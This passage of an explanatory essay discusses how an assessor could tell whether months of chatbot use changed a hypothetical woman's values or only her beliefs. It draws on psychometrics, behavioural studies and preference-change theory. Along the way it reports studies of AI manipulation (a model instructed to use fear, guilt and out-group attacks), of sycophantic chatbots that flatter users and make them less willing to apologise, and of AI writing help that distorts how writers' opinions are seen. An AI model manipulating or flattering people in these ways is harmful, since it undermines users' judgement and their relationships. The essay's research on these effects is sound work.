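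The two-week result is less secure. In the simple formula, regression happens once, between the first rating and the second, so it should cause no further movement by the follow-up. But if people repeat their first answer from memory, regression may not appear until they have forgotten it. That seems to have happened here, because the high control ratings fell during the two weeks (p = 0.005). The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were, which Teng and colleagues take as proof that the persuasion lasted. But the fall in the control ratings also narrowed the gap between the two groups. Teng and colleagues compared the first ratings with the second and the second with the third, but comparing the first with the third would show how much of the chatbot's effect was left.

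An overall index of persuasion was also still higher for the persuasive chatbot after two weeks (p = 0.043), but this doesn't remove the problem of regression to the mean. For the acts the chatbot discussed, the index counted any move in the chatbot's intended direction as positive. For the control acts, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression from the two ends of the scale would largely cancel out.

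The effect sizes in the paper need correcting too. For the move towards strictness after two weeks, the abstract gives a Cohen's d (the average change divided by a standard deviation) of 2.069, and the main text gives 2.269. Either would be extremely large and, with 26 people, would produce a p-value far smaller than the 0.008 the paper reports. The numbers make sense if the figures in the main text are the standard deviations of the changes, not effect sizes. Dividing the average changes by them gives effects of about 0.5 to 0.8, which match the p-values. These effects are still substantial, but the claim that they grew stronger over two weeks doesn't hold up. For strictness, the corrected effect falls from 0.79 just after the chat to 0.65 at the follow-up, and the ratings themselves did not change significantly in between.

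Punishment ratings hardly changed. There was a modest overall effect just after the chats, but it had disappeared two weeks later. The only directional change was a rise at follow-up among people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions to the chatbot targeted immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. But a value guides choices across many situations, and the participants re-rated only the eight acts they had already seen. Despite the paper's title, the experiment shows only that a chatbot can change people's verdicts on particular cases, perhaps for weeks. An assessor looking for a changed value in Mara would want to see her priorities shift on questions she had never discussed with the chatbot.

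### From a group to one person

Averages can reveal shifts that nobody could detect in an individual. Clinicians have the same difficulty when they want to know whether one patient has improved, and they often use the reliable change index:

(second score − first score) / (SD × √(2(1 − *r*)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people, and *r* is again the reliability. The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − *r*), and the 2 is there because both scores contain error. If someone hasn't changed, their index will fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

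In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the personal-focus score had a standard deviation of 0.84 across all four groups before anyone used AI. The effect sizes are also based on this figure. Rahman and colleagues don't give a reliability for the score, but the short questionnaires had reliabilities of .66 to .84 for the four groups of values that make it up. With *r* = 0.8, the bottom of the formula is 0.84 × √0.4, or 0.53. One person would have to move by 1.96 × 0.53, or about 1.04 points, before an assessor could be confident of any change. Even at the top of the range, with *r* = 0.84, the threshold would be 0.93. The average shifts of 0.31 to 0.43 were much smaller than that, but they were detectable because averaging over fifty people makes the random error about seven times smaller.

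Suppose Mara's relative score for nature has dropped by 0.8 since an old questionnaire, and that the same SD and reliability apply (all these figures are illustrative). The drop is below the 1.04 threshold for reliable change, so it could easily be noise, but it could just as easily be real. If her value had truly fallen by 0.8, a single comparison would miss it about two-thirds of the time. A finding of "no reliable change" would therefore be correct about the scores but would be little evidence of whether Mara's values had changed.

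The index also doesn't correct for regression to the mean. As a committed donor, Mara probably started with a very high score for nature, so part of any fall would be expected anyway. A change can be reliable without being unusual. To judge whether she has changed more than people normally do, an assessor should replace the reliability with the correlation between scores over a similar period. Using the two-year correlation of .60 raises the threshold to about 1.5 points.

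If she answered the questionnaire on four separate days and the assessor averaged the results, the threshold would drop from 1.04 to 0.82, assuming that the errors on different days are unrelated. More days would bring it closer to 0.74 but never below, because the error in the single old questionnaire would remain. With four questionnaires from before the chatbot and four from after, the threshold would be 0.52. The earlier questionnaires can't be collected afterwards, so anyone who expects to need this evidence would need to collect several before the person begins using the AI.

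Some of the days should fall just before a session with the chatbot, some just after, and some after a week without it. If Mara's score for nature dips after each session and recovers by the next morning, the chatbot is probably shifting her priorities only temporarily. She should answer the full questionnaire each time, because the short versions that Rahman and colleagues used gave averages that differed by up to 0.37 points on some groups of values, about as much as the effect they were looking for. They balanced the versions across participants, but with only one person, the effect of switching versions could be mistaken for a change in values.

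### When the scale changes its meaning

Mara's answers could also change because she understands the questions differently. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this response shift. After a serious illness, someone may rate the same pain as milder than before because they now know what severe pain is like. Mara may have spent months reading about people who devote their lives to rewilding. If she now says a woman who cares for nature is only "moderately like me", she may care as much as ever but be holding herself to a higher standard.

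The meaning of a phrase can also shift. Before she used the chatbot, "care for nature" might have made her think of old woodland, and now it might make her think of dense housing that keeps a city from sprawling. She could then give the same rating both times even though her view of what nature requires had changed completely. Subtracting her average rating corrects for a general tendency to rate higher or lower, but not for a change that affects only one value.

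Asking Mara to choose between values avoids part of the problem. In research by Bardi and colleagues, Australian adults saw values in sets of six and picked the most and least important in each, so they had no rating scale to use differently. They could still have changed their minds about what the words meant. An assessor can check for that by asking Mara, each time she answers, for an example of what caring for nature would involve. If her examples change from one month to the next while her ratings stay the same, an assessor who looked only at the ratings would miss the change.

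## What conduct and writing reveal

Unlike Mara's answers to a questionnaire, how she spends her money and weekends doesn't depend on how she reads the questions. If she used to spend a Saturday each month clearing brambles in the forest and now spends it canvassing for the housing plan, her brother can see the difference without asking her to rate anything.

### Why a costly choice is better evidence than talk

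An act is good evidence of a value when people who lack the value would rarely do it. People who care nothing for a forest can still say they love it, because saying so is easy and makes a good impression, but few of them would give up a Saturday a month for it. Sacrifice is one thing that deters people who lack the value, whether they would lose money, time, or a friend who disagrees with them.

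Suppose that 90% of people who rank nature highly would tell a relative that they care about it, and that 60% of people who rank it low would say the same. Hearing Mara say it makes the odds that she ranks nature highly 1.5 times as high. If 30% of people who rank it highly would volunteer in the forest every month, against 3% of the others, then seeing her volunteer makes the odds ten times as high. Learning that she doesn't volunteer would only lower them to about 0.72 times their earlier value (0.70/0.97), because most people who care about nature don't volunteer either.

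If Mara stops volunteering or giving after years of doing it, that is stronger evidence of changed values than if she had never started, but it can have ordinary explanations, such as a bad knee or a new organiser she can't stand. An assessor also has to judge the cost of a gift by her circumstances. Twenty pounds a month might be easy to spare until her rent rises, so if she cancelled the gift that month, the rent may be the whole explanation. And if all her friends volunteered, she probably went partly for their company.

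### How closely acts follow values

Single acts correlate only weakly with values. For *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019), Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each of 209 everyday things in the past year. About two weeks later, they filled in the PVQ-RR, a values questionnaire. After allowing for age and gender, the importance people gave to nature correlated .25 with changing a habit to have less impact on the environment, .21 with composting, .14 with fishing or hunting, and only .10 with giving money to charity. A correlation of .10 means that the value accounts for about 1% of the differences between people in how often they give. Gifts to conservation charities would probably correlate more strongly with valuing nature, but Mara's brother still couldn't infer much from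 one cancelled payment.

Skimina and colleagues explain that people act on a value when the situation activates it, so someone who cares about nature won't show it on every occasion. Other values also influence the same act. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reach a similar conclusion from research on attitudes in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*. General attitudes correlate well with patterns of behaviour but not with specific acts, so to predict a specific act, researchers need to measure the person's attitude to that act.

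Patterns do better because the accidents behind each act partly cancel out. The ten acts most closely related to valuing nature had an average correlation with it of about .17, while all ten combined had a correlation of .34. If each of *k* acts correlates *r* with a value, and the acts correlate *c* with one another on average, the combined record correlates

*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

with the value. Setting *r* and *c* both to .17 gives .34 for ten acts, as in the Polish data. If the ten acts were near-copies of one another, with *c* at .9, the result would be only .18. A standing order that has paid the same charity every month for ten years is close to this case, because Mara made one decision and her bank repeated it. Ten different kinds of act would tell her brother far more than ten payments.

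The figure of .34 is probably a little high, since Skimina and colleagues chose the ten acts with the highest correlations in that sample. But they also cite several earlier studies in which people's combined behaviour followed their attitudes more closely than their single acts did. In one of these, *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, Weigel and Newman (1976) measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town and then spent eight months offering them chances to act on those attitudes.

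Some values also show more clearly in behaviour than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that tradition and the desire for excitement were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. The relationship was moderate for universalism, which includes care for nature, and only marginal for benevolence, or concern for the people one is close to. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 2,000 Australian adults and found that the values people considered highly important correlated more strongly with their behaviour one and two years later than less important values did. This was true of universalism and charitable giving. Mara's ten years of gifts are therefore better evidence about her than the Polish average would suggest. But if she has since come to care only moderately about nature, her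 conduct will now be a poorer guide to how much she cares about it.

All these correlations come from comparing different people. Comparing Mara with her own past removes some of the noise, such as how far she lives from the forest, but none of these studies shows how closely a person's conduct follows a change in their values.

### When an AI moves beliefs but not behaviour

An AI can change what people say without changing what they do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance they divided an imaginary sum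 between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements.

A third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal. For half of these people, the model was told not to deceive anyone, and for the other half, it was told to use specific manipulative tactics. Participants gave their view again, and then had two chances to act on it. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and the other cost money. In the policy experiments, for instance, participants could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their final view. They didn't know the group was fictitious.

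The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" means people who began neutral or on the promoted side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Reversed" means people who began on the other side crossed over. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
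|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: view reversed | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked a bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
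| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: view reversed | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy experiments, beliefs and petitions changed together, but donations did not rise significantly, though the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a moderate one. In finance, beliefs and willingness to stake a bonus changed together, while requests for an adviser stayed flat. Such requests are an odd test of conviction, because someone who feels sure may see no need for an adviser. Participants staked the bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so staking it showed confidence in their choice and not necessarily agreement with the AI.

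On health, the AI changed some views but no behaviour. When it was given only a hidden goal, it strengthened fewer people's views than the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users. Akbulut and colleagues point out that these cards were unusually persuasive and that participants found the model repetitive on health.

More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal, yet the outcomes were almost the same. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the AI's position. Those whose conversations contained attacks on an out-group, or attempts to cast doubt on the people and institutions around them, were somewhat more likely to change their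 beliefs. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or the US to make both kinds of commitment in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. A signature can therefore reflect different degrees of conviction in different countries, which is another reason to compare Mara with her own past rather than with other people.

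If she signed a petition for the housing plan, the policy results suggest that a conversation could have prompted it without making her willing to pay for the cause. Her beliefs may have changed even if her donations haven't. But these participants acted within minutes of the conversation, for small sums, on questions narrower than a value, so their behavior is a different kind of evidence from a decision she has kept up for months at real expense.

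### Quarrels that need no change of values

Losing friends doesn't prove that a person's values have changed deeply. If Mara has fallen out with two people from her conservation group, her brother may think that only new values would make her accept that loss. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. The study examined sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them, and found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

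They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

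People who got the sycophantic replies rated themselves more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. Neither effect changed when participants believed a human had written the reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the critical condition. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these differences.

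So Mara could value her friends and the forest as much as ever and still lose those friends because a chatbot kept telling her that she had done nothing wrong. This could happen even if the chatbot never took a side on the housing plan.

The experiments don't show how often this happens. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. They measured mainly intentions and didn't check who later apologised. The recalled conflicts were also fairly minor by design, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper. Even so, Mara's brother should find out what each quarrel was about. Losing a friend because she spoke for the housing plan at a public meeting is better evidence of new priorities than losing one because she wouldn't apologise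 for a missed birthday.

### Writing that an AI helped to produce

Letters and posts used to be good evidence of what a person cared about, because the person had chosen the words. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI chooses many of them. Across three studies, 2,939 people in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writers edited it until they felt it reflected their view. Another 11,091 people, who didn't know that AI was involved, read the paragraphs and judged both the text and its writers.

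In the main study, AI help made writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (7.8), more optimistic (9.6) and less angry (3.7). The writers disliked the idea of AI making them look more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average. Yet they edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said this was because it expressed their opinion better. Warning another group about the distortions did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

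Suppose Mara's old letters about the forest were angry and halting, and her recent letters to the council are cheerful and confident. Her brother might think she has been won over, but AI help tends to produce the same difference in people whose views haven't changed. If the chatbot supplied the reasons as well as the phrasing, a letter that puts economic growth first may express the AI's priorities rather than hers. This last point is an inference, because Röttger and colleagues asked readers about opinions, emotions and personality, not values. It is reasonable, though, since readers usually have to work out a writer's values from the reasons given.

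Asking Mara whether a letter is "really her" won't establish whether it is, because most of the writers in the study would have said yes. Some of them may have been right, since the study defines "distortion" as a difference from how readers saw the writer's own paragraph, and someone who writes badly may express their views less accurately alone than with help. AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant, and by only 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident. Readers can't tell from the finished text whether a hesitant writer was unsure or had only sounded that way.

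Giving the AI a complete draft reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Across 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had only a number to work from, and 6.0 when the writer supplied a full paragraph for it to "improve". An assessor should therefore not assume that a letter is undistorted just because Mara says she only used AI to tidy it up. Writing the letter with AI may also have influenced her, since writing with a slanted assistant shifted people's attitudes in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The letter she signed in March might express a view she didn't hold until April.

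### What other people notice

People who know Mara well have seen conduct that left no record. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire tested when such people judge someone's personality better than that person does. She had 165 people rate their own personalities, collected ratings of them from friends and strangers, and compared all the ratings with behaviour in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity, because self-esteem biases how people rate themselves on these traits. All three groups were about equally good at judging how outgoing a person was.

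Vazire studied traits, not values, but the reasoning partly carries over. Mara's friends may judge better than she does whether she still listens to people who disagree with her, because they can easily see it and she might not want to admit it if she had stopped. They would find it harder to tell how much she privately minds losing the forest.

Mara's relatives are also biased. A brother who hates the housing plan may treat the question of whether she has changed as a question of whether he approves of her, much as some voters in Graham and Coppock's study used a question about change to express support. He will also have a better memory of the dinner where she defended the developers than of the dinners where she talked about owls. Someone who likes the plan may make the opposite mistake and say that she has just come to her senses and hasn't changed.

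An assessor can reduce these biases by asking for incidents and dates instead of judgments, and by speaking to each witness before they hear about the chatbot. Relatives who have talked it over among themselves should count as little more than one witness. If a colleague who welcomes the housing plan reports that Mara used to refuse work from its developer and began accepting it in the spring, the report deserves more weight than her brother's feeling that she isn't herself.

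### What to collect about Mara

Her brother should gather varied records from at least a year before she started using the chatbot and from the months since. Bank statements, volunteering rotas and membership renewals would help, as would notes on her income and health over the same period. He should compare the same seasons, because few people clear brambles in January. He also needs evidence of what she has taken up as well as what she has dropped. If she now gives her Saturdays and her money to a housing charity, a shift in priorities is more likely than if she has just stopped giving. Choices she never discussed with the chatbot, such as how she responds when a different wood is threatened, are especially useful.

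He should give little weight to one-click petitions, standing orders that she may have forgotten, and anything she did straight after a session. Her conduct since he first confronted her is also doubtful evidence, because she might resume her donations to placate him or refuse to out of irritation. Even a clear pattern doesn't show why she acted, since a false belief about the forest could lead to the same acts as a changed value.

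Her most useful texts are those she probably composed alone, such as handwritten cards, voice messages and quick replies to friends. The assessor should compare texts meant for similar readers, since anyone sounds more formal to a council than to a friend. He should also check whether she was already using another AI tool when she wrote the older letters. For recent documents, a saved history of drafts may show which sentences she typed and which she pasted in. Without one, he could ask her to write a page about the forest by hand, without the chatbot, and compare it with a letter she wrote on the same subject before she began using the chatbot. She may repeat phrases she picked up from it, but she will have to choose for herself which reasons to give and which to put first.

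## Telling a changed value from a changed belief

Even if Mara's letters and how she spends her Saturdays prove that she now backs the housing plan, they don't show that her values changed, because people act on both what they want and what they believe. For example, someone who leaves an umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or may expect a dry day.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Before Mara used the chatbot, she thought there was a 0.8 probability that a rare species lived in the forest. Saving the species would have been worth 10 to her, and the housing was worth 5. Keeping the forest therefore had an expected worth of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than 5, so she opposed the plan. The table gives three ways she could have come to support it with the housing still worth 5 to her.

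| What changed | Probability of the species | Worth of saving it | Expected worth of keeping the forest | Worth of keeping it if someone proves the species is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Mara a year ago) | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Her belief | 0.36 | 10 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Her value | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Some of each | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 6 |

In all three cases the forest is now worth 3.6 to her, so she would sign the same petitions and write the same letters. Proof that the species is there would separate a changed belief from a changed value. If only her belief had changed, the forest would then be worth 10 to her, more than the housing's 5, and she would go back to defending it. If only her value had changed, the forest would be worth 4.5, and she would still want the housing.

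### Fixing the facts and varying the stakes

An assessor needs questions that a person whose beliefs had changed would answer differently from a person whose values had changed. Showing Mara proof that the forest holds no rare species would not help, because she would then support the housing whichever had changed.

A single question of this kind can still mislead. In the last row of the table, Mara would return to defending the forest once she had proof, and her brother might conclude that her values were intact, even though she would value the species 40% less than before. Her answer shows only whether saving the species is worth more or less than 5 to her.

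To find out how much more or less Mara now values the forest, the assessor can hold the facts fixed and vary what is at stake. Suppose the plan is for 100 homes and, again for illustration, that twice as many homes would be worth twice as much to her. If the species were certain to be there, Mara would previously have given up the forest only for more than 200 homes. Her limit would still be 200 if only her belief had changed, but it would be 90 if only her value had changed and 120 if both had.

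This measures how much she values the two things relative to each other, but it can't show which value changed. If saving the species were still worth 10 to her and the housing had risen from 5 to 11.1, she would also switch at 90 homes. Her raw questionnaire ratings might help to tell which one changed.

The assessor has to specify every fact that matters to Mara's choice. If Mara thinks the owls would move to the next wood, the figure of 4.5 partly reflects a belief about owls. She may also have come to believe that local families could afford the new homes, or that the council has no other site. A good question would state that the species lives in the forest and would die out without it, that local families could afford the rents, and that nobody can build elsewhere.

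A real survey of the forest would be a better test than hypothetical questions, because her answers to those have no consequences for her. But the chatbot may have taught her to distrust ecologists, in which case she could reject the result and go on acting as before. She should therefore help choose the surveyor and write down beforehand what she would do about each possible finding. If the survey finds the species and she immediately gives a new reason for clearing the forest, her belief about the species probably wasn't why she supported the plan.

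### The pull of charity

Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) addresses a similar problem in philosophy. It imagines an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. Which sentences the speaker accepts depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can't work out either one alone. Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings on that basis.

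David Lewis's 1974 paper of the same title also covers desires. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis's version of charity requires the interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, or roughly those the interpreter would have had in his place. These beliefs and desires should also make sense of what Karl does.

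An assessor who is charitable in this way will be tempted to attribute every change in Mara to new information. Evidence is a good reason to change a belief, so this explanation makes her look sensible. A change in what she ultimately cares about has no comparable support from evidence, so it can look like something that merely happened to her. Her brother has a further motive, because if he thinks any decent person would save the forest, he can go on thinking her decent by supposing that someone misinformed her.

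Charity doesn't always support that explanation. If the evidence for the species is strong and widely known, a charitable interpreter should presume that Mara accepts it, which leaves her values to explain the change. Lewis's version also takes into account a person's life history, which for Mara includes eight months of conversation. An interpreter can reasonably start with charity but must be willing to revise the conclusion in light of her answers.

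### Explaining change without changed tastes

Some economists have made the preference for informational explanations a research policy. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposes that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, so when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes that explains it.

They count more than money as part of a price. In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it. If an hour of listening used to give her one unit of enjoyment and now gives two, each unit takes half as much time, so its price has fallen. She will want more of that enjoyment, even though her tastes haven't changed.

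Advertising works in a similar way on this theory. If a product costs *p* and a buyer thinks each unit of the product provides an amount *g* of what she wants, then by her estimate she pays *p*/*g* for each unit of what she wants. An advertisement that raises *g* from 1 to 2 halves that estimated price, whether or not its claims are true, since Stigler and Becker allow the knowledge that advertising produces to be "real or fancied".

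They would probably treat the chatbot as an advertiser. Mara may always have wanted people and animals to live well, and the chatbot may have convinced her that the housing would do more for that than the forest does. Months of talk about planning may also have made her better at arguing about it, so that she finds a Saturday's canvassing more rewarding than she once would have. She could then canvass more without caring more about housing.

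Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they defend it by how much it helps to explain. It is a useful discipline for economists, who might otherwise say "tastes changed" and stop looking. An assessor who adopted it as a rule would have decided Mara's case in advance. No AI could ever alter anyone's values, because every effect it had would count as information, including the effects of its lies. (Whether lying makes the influence manipulative is a separate question.)

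In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) examines how much the thesis can explain by comparing models that differ in what they allow to change. In classical conditioning, only the person's information changes. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows changes in the beliefs she brings to that information. For example, Mara might learn nothing new but start to doubt an old survey she used to trust. Generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change as well.

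Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, sets out the formula for cases where only desires change. For any option *X*,

new desirability of *X* = old desirability of *X* + Σ (change in desirability of *A*) × (probability of *A* given *X*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *A* that the person has come to see differently. Suppose Mara used to rate the loss of the species at −10 and now rates it at −4.5, a change of 5.5. Clearing the forest has a 0.8 probability of causing that loss, so it becomes more desirable by 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4. With the housing worth 5, clearing goes from −3 to +1.4, and she changes sides.

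The formula also applies to plans that don't affect this forest. A road with a 10% chance of wiping out an equally rare species somewhere else should become more acceptable to her by 0.55. A change in how much she minds such losses should affect her view of every plan that risks one, whereas a new belief about what lives in this forest should not change her view of the road. Her reaction to a threat to a different wood is therefore very useful evidence of whether her values or her beliefs have changed.

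An assessor can't use the formula to find out what changed in the first place. Grüne-Yanoff reports that generalised conditioning can represent any change of preferences. He criticises Bradley's model for leaving open how a person should rearrange her other preferences after one of them changes, and he recommends changing no more than necessary. An assessor might follow that advice by assuming the smallest change that explains Mara's conduct, but this wouldn't settle her case, because in the table a fall in the probability from 0.8 to 0.36 and a fall in worth from 10 to 4.5 are both falls of 55%.

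### When different features come to matter

Mara may also hold the same beliefs as before, and care just as much when she thinks about the matter, but no longer think about it. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) proposes a theory that allows for this, in which people form preferences by attending to some features of the options and ignoring others. A person's ranking of combinations of features stays stable, but her preferences change when different features come to matter to her.

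Their example is a choice of cakes. Someone ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When she considers both features, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. If she stops thinking about health, she prefers the sweet one. She has learned nothing about the cakes, and her ranking of the features is the same.

A defender of fixed tastes could reply that she must have learned something, perhaps how each cake would make her feel. Dietrich and List think this explains some changes but not all. The standard theory of learning requires her to have already given every relevant possibility some probability, so it can't cover things that had never occurred to her. Learning rules possibilities out for good, so it can't easily explain someone who switches back and forth. It also can't explain why a man fighting alcoholism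 refuses to enter a bar. He already knows all about wine, but he expects its attractions to take hold of him inside the bar and reverse his preference.

Mara's brother could check whether her view switches back and forth. If she supports the housing after each session with the chatbot and opposes it after each walk in the forest, the switches probably don't come from changes in what she believes about owls. They may come from what she has just been thinking about, as may the brief shift towards personal interests in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

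To test this explanation, the assessor could remind Mara of the owls without offering new evidence that they are there. If the reminder alone brings back her opposition, the chatbot's talk of rents had probably drawn her attention away from the owls. If she needs to see the survey before she changes her mind, her belief had changed. The reminder should come from someone neutral, since she might agree with her brother only to end the argument.

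One objection is that a theory like this can explain anything, because its user can always claim that some feature had become important. Dietrich and List answer that researchers can specify beforehand which situations bring which features to mind. Even a modest assumption rules out some preferences. If a person can attend to at most three features at a time, and each option either has a feature or lacks it, she can sort the options into at most eight (2³) ranks. Mara's assessor should likewise write down, before asking her, what she is expected to say after a session and after a walk.

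Whether this counts as a change in her values depends partly on how we describe it. Dietrich and List concede that one could treat the stable ranking as a fixed preference over the options as she perceives them. In the terms used here, her value priorities have shifted for as long as she isn't thinking about the owls. If months of reminders made no lasting difference, it would be hard to argue that she still held her old values.

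### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

All these tests assume that Mara acts sensibly on what she wants. Otherwise, she could have the same beliefs and values as before but be serving them badly, perhaps because flattery has made her go along with the chatbot. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't work out what an irrational agent wants from its behavior alone, even by favoring the simplest explanation. The paper is about how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any observer.

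Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, scores every action in every situation by how much she wants it. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into actions, and includes her good sense, mistakes and biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. An explanation of her is a planner and a reward function that together produce this policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, so watching her for longer can't help.

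Conduct alone then rules out no wants at all. Whatever *R* an observer proposes, some planner ignores it and produces π regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair *p* and *R*, and some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she is doing at each moment. In a third, she always does what she wants least. A program for any of these needs little more than a description of π. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because a program that generates *p* and *R* needs only a small addition to generate π.

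Simplicity can't even separate the true explanation from its opposite. If *p* and *R* are the correct planner and wants, we can reverse every want to get −*R* and use a planner, −*p*, that reverses whatever wants it receives before acting on them. The two reversals cancel, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Her conduct is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. On this measure, the explanation that a woman wants the forest cleared and acts sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that she wants it saved and always acts against what she wants.

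Their last step is less secure. They conjecture that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. They support this by pointing to how much people disagree about what is rational. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The results about simplicity also assume a programming language that can express operations such as reversal briefly.

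Nobody would seriously suggest that Mara wants the opposite of everything she pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and people can't derive them from observation alone.

A poker game shows why such assumptions matter. Alice holds a full house, and only an unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She decides to call, which means matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, think his confidence means he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls in both cases, though the motives are opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in practice one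 could learn her motive by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

Mara's assessor does the same thing by finding out whether the species is there. Both tests depend on the assumption that people who know the facts usually choose what they want. That assumption is sensible but becomes doubtful if Mara is tired, eager to please, or afraid of losing face.

An assessor's conclusion can depend entirely on their assumptions about how people make mistakes. Suppose Mara accepts proof of the species and still supports the housing. One assessor thinks adults who know the facts choose for themselves, and concludes that her values changed. Another thinks months of flattery can make people act against their values, and concludes that the chatbot has overridden hers without changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions can fit the same conduct. They say an AI overrides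 a person's wants when it puts her in a situation where she serves them badly, but an assessor can't apply that definition without already knowing what she wants.

The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Mara's assessor should write down the assumptions about her judgement that the finding depends on, so that anyone who disagrees can see where.

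### Asking an AI to infer the values

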